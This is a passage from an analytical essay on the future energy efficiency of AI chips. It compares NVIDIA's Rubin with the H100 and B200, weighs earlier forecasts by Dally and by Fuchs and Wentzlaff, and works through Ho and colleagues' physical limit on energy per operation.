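Multiplying the factors overstates the gain because it applies each one to all of the chip's energy. Better transistors in the processor save little energy in the memory stacks, and sparsity at 2 bits saves no memory traffic. The last row therefore divides the energy into memory, instruction overhead and everything else, and applies each gain only to the parts it affects. In the optimistic case, memory falls from 54 percent of Rubin's original energy to about 8 percent of it, the rest of the chip falls from 46 percent to 5, and the total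 falls to about an eighth.

Both totals assume a task that keeps multipliers and memory busy at once. They also leave out any gain from running more silicon at a lower voltage, partly because TSMC's power savings already depend on lower voltage.

Energy efficiency rose 169-fold in the ten years from the K20X to the H100, or 67 percent a year. Four more years at that pace would bring a further 7.8-fold gain. The optimistic total just reaches that figure, and only if every assumption in the table holds at once. A two- to threefold gain by 2030, or 19 to 32 percent a year, seems much more likely, though that range is a judgment rather than a calculation.

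### Earlier forecasts

On the closing slide of his 2024 talk, Dally forecast a further tenfold gain from better sparsity, number formats and data movement, and another 10 to 100 times from more efficient and specialized models. The slide has no date for either. His hardware figure excludes process improvements. Without them, the optimistic budget gives a factor of 4.7, so a tenfold gain requires something beyond 2-bit arithmetic, such as much heavier pruning that doesn't damage the model.

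In Singapore he gave fewer numbers. NVIDIA will keep up with demand, he said, "if we can keep doubling our performance every GPU generation". He also gave models much of the credit for efficiency. His example was GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014, which beat the larger VGG network with about a tenth of the operations. Using fewer operations saves electricity, as a better chip would, but it doesn't change the energy per operation.

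Fuchs and Wentzlaff made a more pessimistic projection in 2019. For each kind of chip, they plotted the best designs against what their transistors should deliver, fitted both a straight line and a logarithmic curve, and extended both to the best chip possible at 5 nm, which they assumed would be the final node. They projected that energy efficiency would improve by a further factor of 1.4 to 1.7 for GPUs rendering games, and 2.7 to 3.5 for neural networks on FPGAs. The logarithmic curve, which gives the lower numbers, fitted the efficiency data better.

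This projection looks too low for neural networks. Google's TPUs improved 15-fold in BF16 performance per watt from 2017 to 2025, while the upper projection reaches only about 5-fold even with TSMC's gain from 5 nm to 3 nm included. The comparison is loose because the projection was for FPGAs. It was also based on four years of designs, and Fuchs and Wentzlaff warned that such a young field would be harder to predict than graphics.

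### A physical limit far beyond current chips

Ho and colleagues asked how efficient a conventional digital chip could ever become. Their model has two terms for the energy of one FP4 operation, one for switching transistors and one for charging wires:

E = Q × N + C × L × N × V².

Q is the heat released each time a transistor switches. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature releases at least a few times 10⁻²¹ joules, a physical minimum called Landauer's limit. Storing a bit reliably takes 10 to 100 times more, and the model's range for Q is 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules. N is the number of transistor switches per operation. A bare 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch in a given cycle, so N is at least 30. Control circuits could raise it to 3,000.

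The wire term uses the same N, which assumes that each switch charges at least one wire. The capacitance C ranges from 0.2 picofarads per centimeter to today's 2 picofarads per centimeter. The average wire length L is 12.5 to 190 nm, and the voltage V is 0.1 to 0.6 volts.

At the geometric midpoint of every range, the transistors use about 0.00005 pJ per operation and the wires slightly more, for a total near 0.0001 pJ. Ho and colleagues instead drew random values from the ranges, which makes the larger term dominate more often. Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, or 0.0002 pJ per operation.

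The H100 has no FP4 hardware, so the comparison uses FP16. Dividing the FP4 limit by 16, on the rule that multiplication energy grows with the square of the number of bits, gives an FP16 limit of 207 times the H100's efficiency. This estimate is uncertain by a factor of five either way, so a limit of 40 times or 1,000 times the H100's efficiency would not be surprising.

In FP16, the format Ho and colleagues used, NVIDIA's Rubin is 1.2 times as efficient as its 2022 H100, which reduces the remaining possible gain from 207-fold to about 170-fold. In FP4, the limit is still 310 times Rubin's efficiency. The gap is wider in FP4 because real chips gain much less from shorter numbers than the square rule predicts.

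Most of the remaining gap to the limit comes from quantities that have hardly changed. Lowering the voltage from 0.7 volts to the middle of the model's range gives a factor of 8. Shortening the average wire from roughly 240 nm, the estimated length in the H100, to 49 nm gives a factor of 5, and lower capacitance gives a factor of 3. Together they give a factor of nearly 130. The limit shows that physics permits large gains, but it is little guide to whether anyone can reach them by 2030 or 2040.

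The model also leaves out main memory. At 3.9 pJ per bit, reading one 4-bit weight takes 15.6 pJ. A chip at the limit would have to use that weight in about 37,000 multiply-accumulates before the arithmetic used as much energy as the read. But Ho and colleagues also excluded several technologies that might beat the limit: analog computing, arithmetic inside the memory, optical links, and reversible circuits that recover the energy stored in a wire instead of turning it to heat.

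### Rubin as a first test

If number formats and instruction overhead can yield little further improvement, a new generation's gains should come mostly from its process, area and power supply. Rubin is consistent with this. On a log scale, extra power accounts for 59 percent of its gain in dense FP4 throughput over the GB300, compared with about a sixth of the gain from the K20X to the H100.

The remaining gain is no larger than the move to 3 nm should bring, and the shortest number format stayed at 4 bits. Memory bandwidth per watt rose faster than arithmetic performance per watt, which also fits, because data movement uses much of the remaining energy.

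Counting skipped zeros as operations, as Dally's charts do, makes the gain smaller. The B200 delivers 20,000 trillion FP4 operations per second at about 940 W, or 21.3 TOPS/W. Rubin delivers 50,000 trillion at 2,300 W, or 21.7 TOPS/W, a gain of 2 percent in two years. This comparison understates Rubin's improvement, because its kind of sparsity should get more use. Rubin also has a lower power setting that probably delivers about 18 TOPS/W without counting skipped zeros, compared with 15 at full power.

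TSMC's packaging plans suggest that later chips will keep getting larger. The company now makes packages 5.5 times the size of the largest possible die and plans one of 14 times for 2028, with room for about ten large compute dies and 20 memory stacks. Ten dies at Rubin's power per die would draw 11.5 kilowatts. Even with the full power savings of N2P and A16, the package would draw around 6 kilowatts. It would be several times faster than Rubin, mostly because of its size.

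A 2-bit number format that preserves the quality of large models would be evidence against this reading. So would a chip whose energy-efficiency gain, at equal precision, is at least twice the gain from its manufacturing process.

### Two readings of the next decade

Past gains give some reason for optimism. Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected neural-network chips to reach a limit, which TPUs then exceeded. A forecast made in 2016 would have missed tensor cores. NVIDIA also says GPU software is speeding up its engineering, shortening the preparation of photomasks (the stencils for printing a chip) from two weeks to overnight and making some steps of chip design as much as 15 times faster. Dally says a new GPU takes about 3,000 person-years to design, so faster tools could let engineers try many more ideas.

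The earlier gains removed large, obvious waste. Overhead took 95 percent of the energy of a scalar FP16 instruction, and 28 of every 32 bits turned out to be unnecessary. No waste of that size is left in the arithmetic. Faster chip design doesn't lower the voltage or speed up the foundry's process development either. Wei told investors that a new process now takes five to seven years from development to high-volume production, and that "there are no shortcuts".

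The same facts can also be read pessimistically. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider further gains from shorter formats implausible. Without those gains, designers would have to use more silicon to improve performance. In *Area Bloating and the Future of Specialization*, Yu and Wentzlaff (2026) modeled accelerators over the next eight process nodes, from 3 nm to one called A1.8. They estimated that matching past performance gains would take at least 78 times the chip area and 117 times the manufacturing cost.

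That estimate assumes current approaches continue, but Yu and Wentzlaff suggest alternatives. Stacking dies fits more silicon into the same footprint. It also multiplies power density, but for a limited number of layers the density levels off, and liquid cooling can keep all the silicon switched on. They also propose accelerators that can change their function to a limited extent, so that one block of silicon serves several purposes. Dally has a similar long-term plan for a GPU with blocks that a compiler configures into custom circuits for each program. Both ideas save area more directly than energy.

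A better reply to the pessimists is that customers pay for answers. Even if energy per operation improves by only 20 or 30 percent a year, energy per answer could fall much faster, because models can need fewer operations and systems can read each weight fewer times. In Dally's forecast, models contribute at least as much of the gain as hardware does. These gains depend on the model and how it is run, so a chip's specification doesn't show them.
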